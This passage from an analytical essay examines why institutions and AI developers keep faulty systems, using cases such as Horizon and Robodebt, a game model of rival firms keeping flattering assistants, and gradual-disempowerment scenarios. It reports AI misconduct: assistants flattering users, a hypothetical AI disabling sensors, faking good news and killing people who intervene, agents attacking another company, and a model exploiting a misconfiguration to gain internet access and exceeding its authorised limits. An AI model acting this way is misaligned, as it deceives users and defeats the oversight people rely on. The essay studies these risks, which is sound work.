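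### Leaving a supplier and leaving the class

Changing supplier corrects an error only if the new supplier's system makes it less often. The insurer expected fewer mistakes from the rival system. If the rival had also trained its model for approval, and that model agreed with mistaken customers just as often, the insurer would spend €200,000 on switching without correcting the error.

This can be written as a simple comparison. If the error costs a firm h(A) a month with its present supplier and h(B) with another, and changing costs S, then changing is worthwhile over N months only if

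N · (h(A) − h(B)) > S.

When both systems have the same fault, the left side is zero. Reducing S then lowers what the firm wastes but does not help it correct the error.

To get away from a fault shared by every supplier, the firm has to leave the whole class of AI systems trained this way. If no other kind of AI can do the job, that means exit. If the firm pays w more each month to work without AI and X once to make the change, exit is worthwhile only if

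N · (h(A) − w) > X.

Suppose the insurer would need 40 people at €5,000 a month each to answer its customers without the AI system. It would save the system's €20,000 monthly fee, so w is €180,000. Even if the error cost the insurer €15,000 a month and leaving would end that loss, the insurer would be €165,000 a month worse off if it left. Cheaper migration between suppliers would not change this figure, because the insurer would still have to pay the 40 people.

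Suppliers probably share some faults, since the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often sided with users who were in the wrong. But that result was an average, so some models may have been much better than others, and a firm could correct part of the error by switching to a better one. Most rivals will fall between the extremes in the two comparisons, having the same fault to a greater or lesser degree.

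Using several suppliers doesn't solve the problem either. In IBM's survey, 45% of executives said their organisation used two or three AI suppliers and 28% said four or more. Fragmentation within the organisation ranked first among the reasons for this variety, and a wish to reduce risk ranked last. A firm with four suppliers can survive an outage or a price rise at one of them, but gets much less protection from a fault they all share.

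Easy switching between suppliers could even make it more expensive for a firm to stop using AI. A firm that knows it can replace a failed model within hours has less reason to keep people who can do the work without AI. It may also give AI more important tasks, because it no longer worries about depending on one company. Both decisions could be sensible as far as outages are concerned and still leave the firm less able to manage without AI.

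### Rules on switching and exit plans

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is meant to make it easier to leave cloud and other remote computing services. As adopted in 2023, it bars suppliers from requiring more than two months' notice from a customer. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge customers for switching.

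These rules address fees and delay, which are only part of the cost. None of the insurer's €200,000 was a leaving fee, so the ban would not reduce it. The Act gives customers a right to take the data they put into a service and the data it produced for them, but it excludes material protected by the supplier's intellectual property or trade secrets. The insurer could therefore expect to take its documents and conversation records, but perhaps not a model it had fine-tuned.

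A right to take something also does not ensure that another system can use it. Garland contrasts AI with email, which had an open standard in 1982, before any commercial supplier was large enough to prevent one. Office software took about two decades to reach much less complete compatibility. TechTarget's *7 best practices to avoid AI vendor lock-in* argues that AI suppliers have little reason to agree on standards while they are still competing on what makes them different.

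Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to maintain exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. An insurer that followed these rules would know much more about its prompts, connections and tests than one that had never considered leaving its supplier.

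DORA mainly addresses the risk that a supplier might fail or become unsuitable, so an exit plan can rely on switching to another AI supplier. Bringing the service in-house could still mean using AI, since the firm might run an openly published model on its own computers. A firm could therefore have a thorough, tested plan and still be unable to do the work without AI. To prepare for a fault common to all suppliers, it would also need drills in working without AI.

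### One-dollar deals in the US government

The US government has let its agencies start using AI almost for free. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency and to Google's Gemini for 47 cents. By May 2026, according to Garland, 3.4 million government users had gained access to AI through such deals. That is slightly more than the estimated size of the federal workforce, but it counts everyone with access, whether or not they use the systems.

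Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, filed protests with the Government Accountability Office, arguing that the deals were "100% designed to get people locked in". The deals generally included the suppliers' chat interfaces but not the API access that agencies would need in order to build software that could work with several suppliers. The office dismissed the protests for lack of jurisdiction, without considering whether the deals created lock-in.

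Garland fears that AI will become as hard to replace as Microsoft's software. In April 2025, after Microsoft had become very difficult to replace over about three decades, the Department of Veterans Affairs signed a contract with the company worth $4.65 billion, or $930 million a year. The comparison shows how expensive dependence can become, but not that agencies will become dependent on AI. Several AI suppliers offered nearly free access at the same time, so an agency can compare them before any one becomes established.

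Without API access, agencies cannot build systems that work with any supplier, but they also cannot build as much around a single one. An agency whose staff only use a chat window has few tool connections or workflows to replace. Its main obstacles to switching would be retraining staff, moving saved work and any attachment people had formed to the assistant.

Garland expects this attachment, which he calls "emotional incumbency", to become an important hidden obstacle to leaving, partly because suppliers tune their assistants to please people. The protests over GPT-4o make that plausible for some individual users, but they do not show that officials would keep a system for the same reason. GSA has proposed a contract clause covering data ownership and other terms, which Garland considers useful but insufficient. An agency could also negotiate the terms for leaving before it depends on the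 system. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at Gartner, advises businesses to settle in the original contract how much of their data, models and agents they can take with them when they leave, and to avoid long commitments while the technology is changing quickly.

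## Public bodies that kept faulty systems after the faults were known

Good exit terms help an agency only if someone decides to use them. Some public bodies have kept faulty systems for years after their own staff learned of the faults, while others have dropped them within days. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software: the accounting system in British post offices, an Australian scheme that billed people for benefit debts they did not owe, and the algorithm that graded England's school exams in 2020.

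### Why institutions are harder to change than purchases

The political scientist Paul Pierson extended Arthur's model of competing technologies to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Arthur had traced increasing returns to set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. Pierson built on the economist Douglass North to argue that public institutions have all four.

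A benefits agency's laws, offices and software, for example, cost a great deal to set up, so extending them is cheaper than starting again. Staff and claimants spend years learning its rules. Banks, courts and the tax office arrange their records to fit, and each gains if the others keep the same arrangement. Charities train advisers in the agency's procedures and lawyers specialise in them because they expect it to last, so more people would lose from a change.

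Large firms have these features too, but their customers can leave, and a rival can profit by serving them better. Someone who gets a wrong decision on a benefit claim can't take the claim to another government. Politics also has no equivalent of price or profit to show that something is going wrong. Even officials who have recognised a mistake may have to correct it under rules that earlier politicians made hard to change, often to constrain their opponents. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that someone can usually make money by moving a market to a better option. Pierson replies that no investor can patent a better public institution and collect the gains.

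Politicians also have short time horizons. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to address Social Security's long-term finances. Stockman refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. In the timing model described earlier, ending a harm of 10 a year cost 50 and was worth 200. A minister who ignored everything after an election two years away would count a benefit of at most 20, and so would leave the error alone.

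Pierson's argument is mainly theoretical. Much of his evidence is that parties, associations and policies last a long time, but institutions that work well would also last. He notes that governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric units. But the switching costs in that case were fairly low once everyone changed together, and Pierson doubts that governments will often force a change when the switching costs themselves are high.

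### The cost of admitting an error

A public body that admits its system was wrong may have to compensate people, reopen old decisions and explain who knew about the faults. These burdens grow with every decision the system has affected.

Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 wrong decisions a year, each costing a claimant £1,000. Admitting the error after five years would cost the office £50 million. Staying silent for another five years would raise the bill to £100 million, but the office would pay only if someone proved the fault. Officials who put the chance of that at 30% would expect silence to cost £30 million, so it would look cheaper to them even though it harms claimants in another 50,000 decisions. Admission would look cheaper only if they put the chance above 50%.

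Individual officials have even more reason to stay silent, because the public pays the compensation, while those who approved the system may lose their careers.

None of this is a switching cost, because the Post Office owes the £50 million whether it replaces the system or keeps it. It could also replace the system without admitting the fault, or admit the fault and still have no replacement. The Post Office both denied the fault and was unable to replace the system, and these problems therefore need different remedies.

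### Two decades of denial at the Post Office

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of these branches, and the Post Office held them liable under their contracts for money missing from their accounts. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, discovered before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had not happened.

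Subpostmasters began complaining about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the system could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. Between 2000 and autumn 2013 it used that data to prosecute people in England and Wales, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. The BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon* reports that 983 people were convicted. Thousands more were held responsible for losses that were not their fault.

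In 2010 the Post Office moved to a new version of Horizon, also from Fujitsu, without having to admit that the old one was faulty. The new version also sometimes showed false losses, and the Post Office kept denying that the system was at fault.

About 555 claimants eventually took the Post Office to court. The Post Office spent £100 million defending itself, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*. In 2019 the High Court found that the Horizon IT system contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a "material risk" that these had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, as quoted in The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*.

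Most of the harm up to this point had little to do with switching costs. The Post Office could have investigated disputed losses and stopped prosecuting people without replacing Horizon, and it later did much of this while Horizon kept running. It had stopped bringing its own prosecutions by the end of 2013. A serving subpostmaster told the BBC that after the 2019 judgment the Post Office became more likely to settle large disputes in the subpostmaster's favour. When it extended Fujitsu's contract in November 2024, it removed the company's duty to support prosecutions, according to its notice *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (March 2025).

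The eventual bill shows why officials might have feared admitting the fault and how much the delay cost. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, because reopening them one at a time would have taken too long. By late November 2026, a police investigation was focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

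### Failed attempts to replace Horizon

The Post Office first tried to replace Horizon while still denying that the system was faulty. Its answer to a *Freedom of Information Request* (2024) lists an IBM contract awarded in 2014 and a search for another system in 2021. A later project, New Branch IT, was meant to build a replacement in-house. Government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable", according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*, and the Post Office abandoned it in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

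| Period | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | New system from IBM | Cancelled after a review |
| 2021 | Search for another supplier's system | Rejected because of disruption, cost and the time needed |
| To November 2022 | Move Horizon to Amazon's data centres | Abandoned at a cost of £31 million |
| About 2021–2025 | New Branch IT, built in-house | Abandoned after the budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion |
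| From 2025 | Buy a system from outside | Contract signed in 2026, system not yet in branches |

Asian Trader, reporting on a BBC investigation, puts the loss on the IBM project at £40 million. It adds that the Post Office has spent more than £600 million on Horizon since deciding to replace it. According to the same report, the Post Office could not modify or replace the system without Fujitsu because it did not own the rights to the core software.

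In November 2025 the Post Office published a second notice, also called *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), which extended the contract to 31 March 2027 for £41 million before tax. In it, the Post Office described Horizon as five systems in one, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, all written in outdated versions of programming languages. It argued that another company could not simply take Horizon over, and that every alternative on the market would need significant development or customisation.

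The Post Office had a legal reason to stress these difficulties, because it was relying on a rule that let it extend the contract if technical or economic reasons prevented a change of supplier. But the record of failed projects suggests that replacement really was hard. Poor management made it harder. A former chairman and the chief financial officer told the inquiry that New Branch IT lacked governance, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*, and the government has blamed past under-investment for the continued use of Horizon. The money and time lost in this way were avoidable, so a well-run change would have taken less of both than the full history suggests.

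In August 2026 OneView Commerce (2026) announced a £141 million contract to supply new tills for all branches. Its chief executive promised that the system would need no customisation, but no branch has tested this yet. OneView was still working out timelines with the Post Office and Accenture, so Horizon was still in use in late 2026, 27 years after its introduction and seven years after the judgment. It will probably outlast Fujitsu's contract, because Accenture is taking over its daily running while the new system is introduced.

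It is still unclear how faulty the current version is. In a YouGov survey, more than half of subpostmasters reported unexplained shortfalls. Some of these could be counting mistakes, but the inquiry's chair, who had earlier assumed the current version was much more robust than earlier versions, has warned that this assumption may not be wholly justified.

The Police National Computer, which British police use to check criminal records, suggests how long replacement can take when nobody is hiding a fault. It dates from 1974. The government began a programme to replace it in 2016 and expected to finish by 2020, according to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*. The new system already works, but the government does not expect to switch off the old one until late 2027 or early 2028, because every organisation connected to it has to move first. It is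 paying Fujitsu £9.5 million to maintain the old system for the year to March 2027. This is the coordination problem that Pierson described, and it has helped delay the change by more than seven years.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much easier to stop than Horizon, yet it ran for more than four years. The government wanted to find people who had not reported money they earned while claiming benefits. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. The scheme divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

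This was badly wrong for people with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the rest, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme would treat them as having hidden income while claiming, and they would have to find old payslips or bank statements to disprove it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The government started the scheme in 2015 anyway and automated it the following year. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other people with similar debts could not learn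 from them. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the department left that advice in draft.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful and shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government returned what it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The total is more than A$1.3 billion before legal and administrative costs, and over half of that was refunds of money people had never owed.

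The government could have stopped Robodebt without a new computer system. Staff could have gone back to asking for evidence of what people had earned each fortnight, although this was slower and would have recovered less money. Robodebt lasted because the government wanted the savings and officials did not act on the legal advice they had. A better contract or a tested replacement would not have changed either.

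### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government corrected a third system in four days. The pandemic forced the government to cancel exams in 2020, so England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. Ofqual then used an algorithm to fit each ranking to the school's past results, adjusted for the ability of that year's pupils. A strong pupil at a school that had rarely produced top grades could therefore receive a lower grade than the teachers had estimated.

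Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered almost 40% of the teachers' grades. Scotland had withdrawn its own adjusted grades two days earlier. Pupils in England protested, and on 17 August Ofqual and the government announced that pupils would receive their teachers' grades unless the algorithm had given them a higher one. The head of Ofqual resigned later that month.

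The teachers' grades used instead were not obviously more accurate. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third, and universities had to find room for more students who had met their offers. But the teachers' grades already existed, so using them required a decision and some recalculation, not new technology.

### Why some corrections came faster

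The cases differ in several ways that could explain how quickly the authorities acted.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Exam algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | 27 years and continuing | More than 4 years | 4 days after A-level results |
| Visibility of harm | Separate losses in separate branches | Individual letters over several years | Almost 40% of grades lowered on one morning |
| Power of those harmed | Low until they organised and sued | Low, many had little money for lawyers | High, with families, schools and MPs involved |
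| Substitute | None ready | Slower checks using actual earnings | Teachers' grades already collected |

The availability of a substitute does not fully explain why some public bodies dropped faulty systems sooner than others, because Australia had one and still kept Robodebt for years. In that case, how visible the harm was and how little power the affected people had seem to matter more. A pupil in England could compare a grade with what teachers expected and learn the same day that thousands of others had the same complaint. Someone who received a Robodebt letter, or who ran a village post office with a shortfall, saw only their own case and could easily believe the mistake was theirs.

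Visibility cannot explain the whole difference either. Horizon's faults have been public since 2019, and a television drama in 2024 made the victims famous. The Post Office now openly wants to replace Horizon, but branches still use it because they cannot trade without a till system and no replacement is ready. Most plausibly, visibility and political power largely determined how long the authorities denied the fault, while the lack of a substitute determined how long they kept the system after accepting it was faulty.

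This is an interpretation, because there are too few cases to measure an effect. The exam algorithm had every advantage for quick correction at once, including a fixed deadline, because pupils were due to receive another set of results on 20 August. It was also new, so nobody had built anything around it and there were few past decisions to reopen. These cases were included because the systems failed conspicuously, and even the quick correction followed a public failure. Agencies that find an error and fix it quietly leave much less of a record, so these cases cannot show how often public bodies keep a system they know to be faulty.

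### A city chatbot that gave unlawful advice

In October 2023 New York City launched a generative AI chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI services, to answer questions from business owners. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* that the chatbot was giving false legal advice. It had told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and employers they could take a share of workers' tips, both of which are illegal in the city.

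The administration of Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warnings. In January 2026, almost two years after the report, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he intended to close it as he looked for budget savings.

Switching costs probably do not explain that delay. The chatbot was a small addition to services that people could already reach by telephone or on the city's website, so the city could have switched it off with little disruption. Closing it became a stated aim only after a change of mayor. A new mayor can close a predecessor's project without admitting a mistake of his own, so reluctance to admit a mistake may have been a larger obstacle than the difficulty of replacing the chatbot. But the Adams administration may also have believed that it could improve the chatbot, and one case is not enough to decide between these explanations.

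### What carries over to approval-trained AI

People kept Horizon and Robodebt in place. Neither of these systems, nor the exam algorithm, was trained for approval or acted to prevent its own removal. Agencies would have the same reasons for denial and delay with an AI system, because liability depends on the decisions an agency has made with a system, not on how developers built it. If a ministry had assessed claims for five years with an assistant that tended to agree with its officials, it might have to reopen those claims even if a corrected model were available immediately.

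Faults could take longer to recognize in a system trained for approval. Horizon's victims knew that something was wrong because they were losing money. An assistant that confirms an official's first impression of a case pleases the official, while the applicant sees only a refusal and may not know that AI was involved. Few people would complain, and officials would probably attribute those complaints to disappointment at being refused. Complaints and court cases eventually exposed both Horizon and Robodebt. With few complaints to rely on, an agency using such an assistant would need another way to find errors, such as having independent staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the assistant's advice.

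The model should usually be much easier to replace than Horizon, especially where staff use it only through a chat window. But a replacement trained on similar ratings could have the same fault, as the new version of Horizon did in 2010.

Reopening past decisions made with a language model's advice may be harder than it was in Australia, where officials could search for every debt that relied on averaged income. A language model can give different advice on similar cases, and the final decision does not show whether that advice influenced the official. Unless the agency has stored the question, the answer and the model version for each case, it may be unable to tell which people it has to compensate. It would then have to review every case or leave some errors uncorrected, and either prospect gives officials another reason not to admit the fault.

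## Competition and the cost of correcting alone

Fear of losing customers to rivals normally pushes a company to fix the faults in its product. But training an AI system for approval can produce a fault that customers like, and a company that fixes it may lose customers to rivals that don't.

### Two companies with the same flaw

Suppose two companies sell assistants that flatter their users. Each earns 10 a year before counting the effects of the flattery. A company loses 3 a year to complaints and lawsuits if it keeps the flattery, and spends the equivalent of 1 a year on retraining and testing if it corrects it. If only one company corrects it, some users move to the more flattering assistant, and profit worth 4 a year moves with them.

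| | B keeps the flaw | B corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the flaw** | A earns 7, B earns 7 | A earns 11, B earns 5 |
| **A corrects it** | A earns 5, B earns 11 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

Company A earns more by keeping the flaw whatever B does. It earns 7 instead of 5 if B also keeps the flaw, and 11 instead of 9 if B corrects it. B faces the same choice, so both keep the flaw and earn 7 each, though they would earn 9 each if both corrected it. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. The table leaves out the harm to users, and including it would make joint correction look even better.

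Call the company's own loss from the flaw h, the cost of correction c, and the profit that moves to a rival m. Correcting alone pays only if h > c + m, while correcting together pays if h > c. The companies are stuck when

c < h < c + m,

which here is 1 < 3 < 5.

Only c is a switching cost. A company that corrects the flaw pays c whatever its rival does, whereas m disappears if both companies act. If a government paid all of c, neither company would act alone, because it would still give up 4 to avoid a loss of 3. A law requiring both to correct the flaw would work, and so would a fine of more than 2 a year for keeping it.

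The companies might also keep a promise to each other. A company that broke it would gain 2 in the first year, then lose 2 in every later year if its rival went back to flattery in response. Keeping the promise therefore pays for any company that values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today. Each company would have to check on the other, which is feasible for flattery, since Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models from outside. A promise about training done in private is much harder to check, and each additional company is another that might break it.

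Clarke gives an example from New Zealand. Each Maori chief needed guns, and trade with the British made the Maori better off at first, but together the chiefs' choices contributed to the Maori losing control of their future.

### How competition builds reliance

Three accounts describe how such pressure could make a whole society rely on AI systems that do not serve it. In all three, this reliance grows without the AI systems planning it.

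Christiano published a second story two years after *What failure looks like*. In it, the economy automates so fast that people can judge AI systems only by their results. When the results prove false, people improve the measurements. After a factory and its auditors report earnings that never existed, owners penalise their systems whenever someone later corrects an audit. After drones in a war game let a city fall while its communications still looked normal, the military starts checking satellites too. These repairs work, but each adds monitoring that people understand less well.

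In Christiano's story, people can at first still shut the new factories down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Later the monitoring grows so complicated that nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. The AI systems resist people only at the end, when they disable the sensors, send back good news and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano considered this story less likely than others because it assumes that alignment is harder, and society more competent, than he expected.

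*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario that begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Companies that don't use it fall behind, and the most automated ones start trading mainly with each other. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Its goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that it harms consumers. Countries that regulate it strictly lose business to other countries, and most of the strict ones relax their rules.

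People in this story become certain that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, but by then the factories are well defended and supply their basic needs. In one version, citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The web eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

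Critch also tells versions of the story in which engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, and the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant: the group will get there even if one member wanders off or a different person leads. If he is right, correcting one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place. One reader objected that a company whose AI served its shareholders faithfully could be just as automated and efficient, so competition alone doesn't explain why the companies would exhaust the oxygen. The outcome also requires AI systems with the wrong goals, which competition then makes hard to give up.

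*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a shorter and more general account. AI systems first write emails, then run departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of business, a company needs more AI just to keep up, and managers who insist on checking everything hold their companies back. People lose the skills to take over again. Stopping becomes impossible when essential infrastructure and markets can no longer run without AI, because switching it off would destroy people's livelihoods. Armed forces also become unable to stop using AI when a force without it would lose to one that has it.

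An agreement between rivals would help only in some of these situations. It could work at the stage of Christiano's story when countries can still stop together. It would not be enough once people depend on the production web for food, or on automated infrastructure for their livelihoods, because they would suffer even if every country stopped together. Similarly, if years of competition raise the cost of correction in the two-company example from 1 to 4, correcting together leaves each company with 6, less than the 7 it earns by keeping the flaw. Competition can therefore create a dependence that remains after the competition has ended. This fits Rohin Shah's comment on Clarke's five mechanisms, in which he expected lock-in to come mainly from dependency and opposition, and less from competitive pressure.

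None of the three accounts includes an estimate of how fast the cost of a joint halt would rise. They describe how the process could work, and how convincing they are depends on whether real companies and governments would let it continue that long.

### Why institutions might stop listening

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the same process would weaken the people who might demand a correction. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for people's work may matter more.

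Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what people want because workers have money to spend. States educate their citizens and give them rights partly because they need citizens who will pay taxes, work, and serve as soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect income from AI to have a similar effect.

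Suppose a hospital's AI system keeps giving nurses dangerous shifts. The nurses can threaten to strike, and the hospital has to listen because it cannot treat patients without them. If machines did most of the nursing, a strike would barely disrupt the hospital. The fault would be no harder to fix, but the nurses would have lost their best means of forcing the hospital to fix it. Similarly, police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its own population. An automated force would remove that limit, and a government could also use AI to predict protests and break them up early.

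Competition pushes companies and states to hand decisions to AI, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind other states. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, so the loss of skills can begin before AI is good enough to do the work.

Using one institution to protect people from another may not help for long. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and give the money to everyone. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human influence could decline beyond recovery even if each AI system did what its owner asked, though their paper does not measure any of these effects. A version of the paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning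 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Objections and replies

The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages might disappear but points out that people would still own the machines. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Because only a few people own much capital, it predicts extreme inequality of power, with a small group of people still in control.

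Kulveit replied that ownership and taxation both rely on the state, which would then have to bear more of the burden. Formal authority may also come to carry little real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government raises or spends them. Another reader answered that kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this.

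The critic also doubts that leaders would let competition ruin them. A few dozen people run the most important governments and AI companies. They deal with each other repeatedly, so a promise between them could hold for the reason given in the two-company example, and honest AI advisers could warn them of the danger. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the parties have to divide the gains from cooperation, and no division is obviously right. Some leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a century and left AI in control afterwards.

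The scenario closest to approval training comes from the critic's attempt to make the theory more convincing. With about 20 leading AI companies and several competing groups of countries, sellers might offer assistants that flatter people ever more subtly. Customers who didn't want to hear that their choices were harmful would buy assistants that played the harm down. Some companies would still sell truthful assistants, but most customers would dismiss the warnings, and too few would choose honest advice to correct the error.

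Because the process is gradual, people may also have time to study it as it happens and use AI to help fix it. This assumes that they remain able to act throughout the process, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics rely on the state to rescue the economy, or on culture to rescue the state, when all three would be growing less dependent on people at the same time.

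Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that theories of gradual disempowerment describe the pressures that make the problem worse but leave out organised resistance. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have more recently gone on strike over AI. Skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds under different laws, so a worldwide and permanent loss of influence is less likely than these theories imply.

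These examples suggest that some people would probably resist the change openly, but the Luddites did not stop the machines. Jedlička also expects people whose jobs and businesses depend on AI to form a wealthy political group that defends it. Conflict could therefore cause a correction or prevent one, depending on how many people relied on the system by then.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers have said that competition keeps them from slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development.

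Anthropic had already changed its policy for a similar reason. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The two-company example predicts this, since a company far ahead of its rivals has much less to lose by stopping alone.

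OpenAI's behaviour fits the example less well, because it paused training alone more than once. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and also stopped using them internally. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had blocked the models' internet access and fixed flaws that its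 own test agents had found.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

These decisions show that a company can act alone despite competition. But they fit the example, in which a company corrects a flaw alone if its own loss from the flaw is large enough. An AI system that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and regulation. Flattery mostly harms users, many of whom don't notice, so the developer has less reason to correct it. The pauses were also short, and a rival can make only limited gains in 11 days.

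On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that any of the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, and named competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles. At the end of September, the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

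### What happened after October

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. On 30 November Amodei called for legislation that would let the government block the training or release of dangerous models. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limits as safeguards improved.

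On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next main model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also transferred dozens of engineers to safety and security work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Because Anthropic was not reacting to an emergency, its delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a developer will slow down alone. But smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

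Investors did not seem to mind. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer Chinese version of the article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day. The rise may have had other causes, since a broker recommended the shares the same day and they joined a major stock index. A longer delay could cost more and affect the business in the second half of 2027.

Developers may also want a joint slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety. Each new model costs more than the last, so spending less on the race would let them profit sooner. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accused Anthropic of seeking rules that only large companies can afford. Under competition law, a court could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as an illegal cartel. UA.News reported that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.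 A law that applied to every company would remove that risk and stop any of them from gaining by refusing to take part.

### Stopping a model that nobody uses yet

Most of these decisions concerned training or models that customers did not yet have. No hospital had planned its staffing around GPT-6.1 Astra, and no users had grown attached to it. OpenAI lost future sales and perhaps some of its lead by shelving it, but nobody had to retrain staff or rebuild software. The example of the two companies concerns a flaw in products that people already use, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether a developer would give up customers to correct such a flaw.

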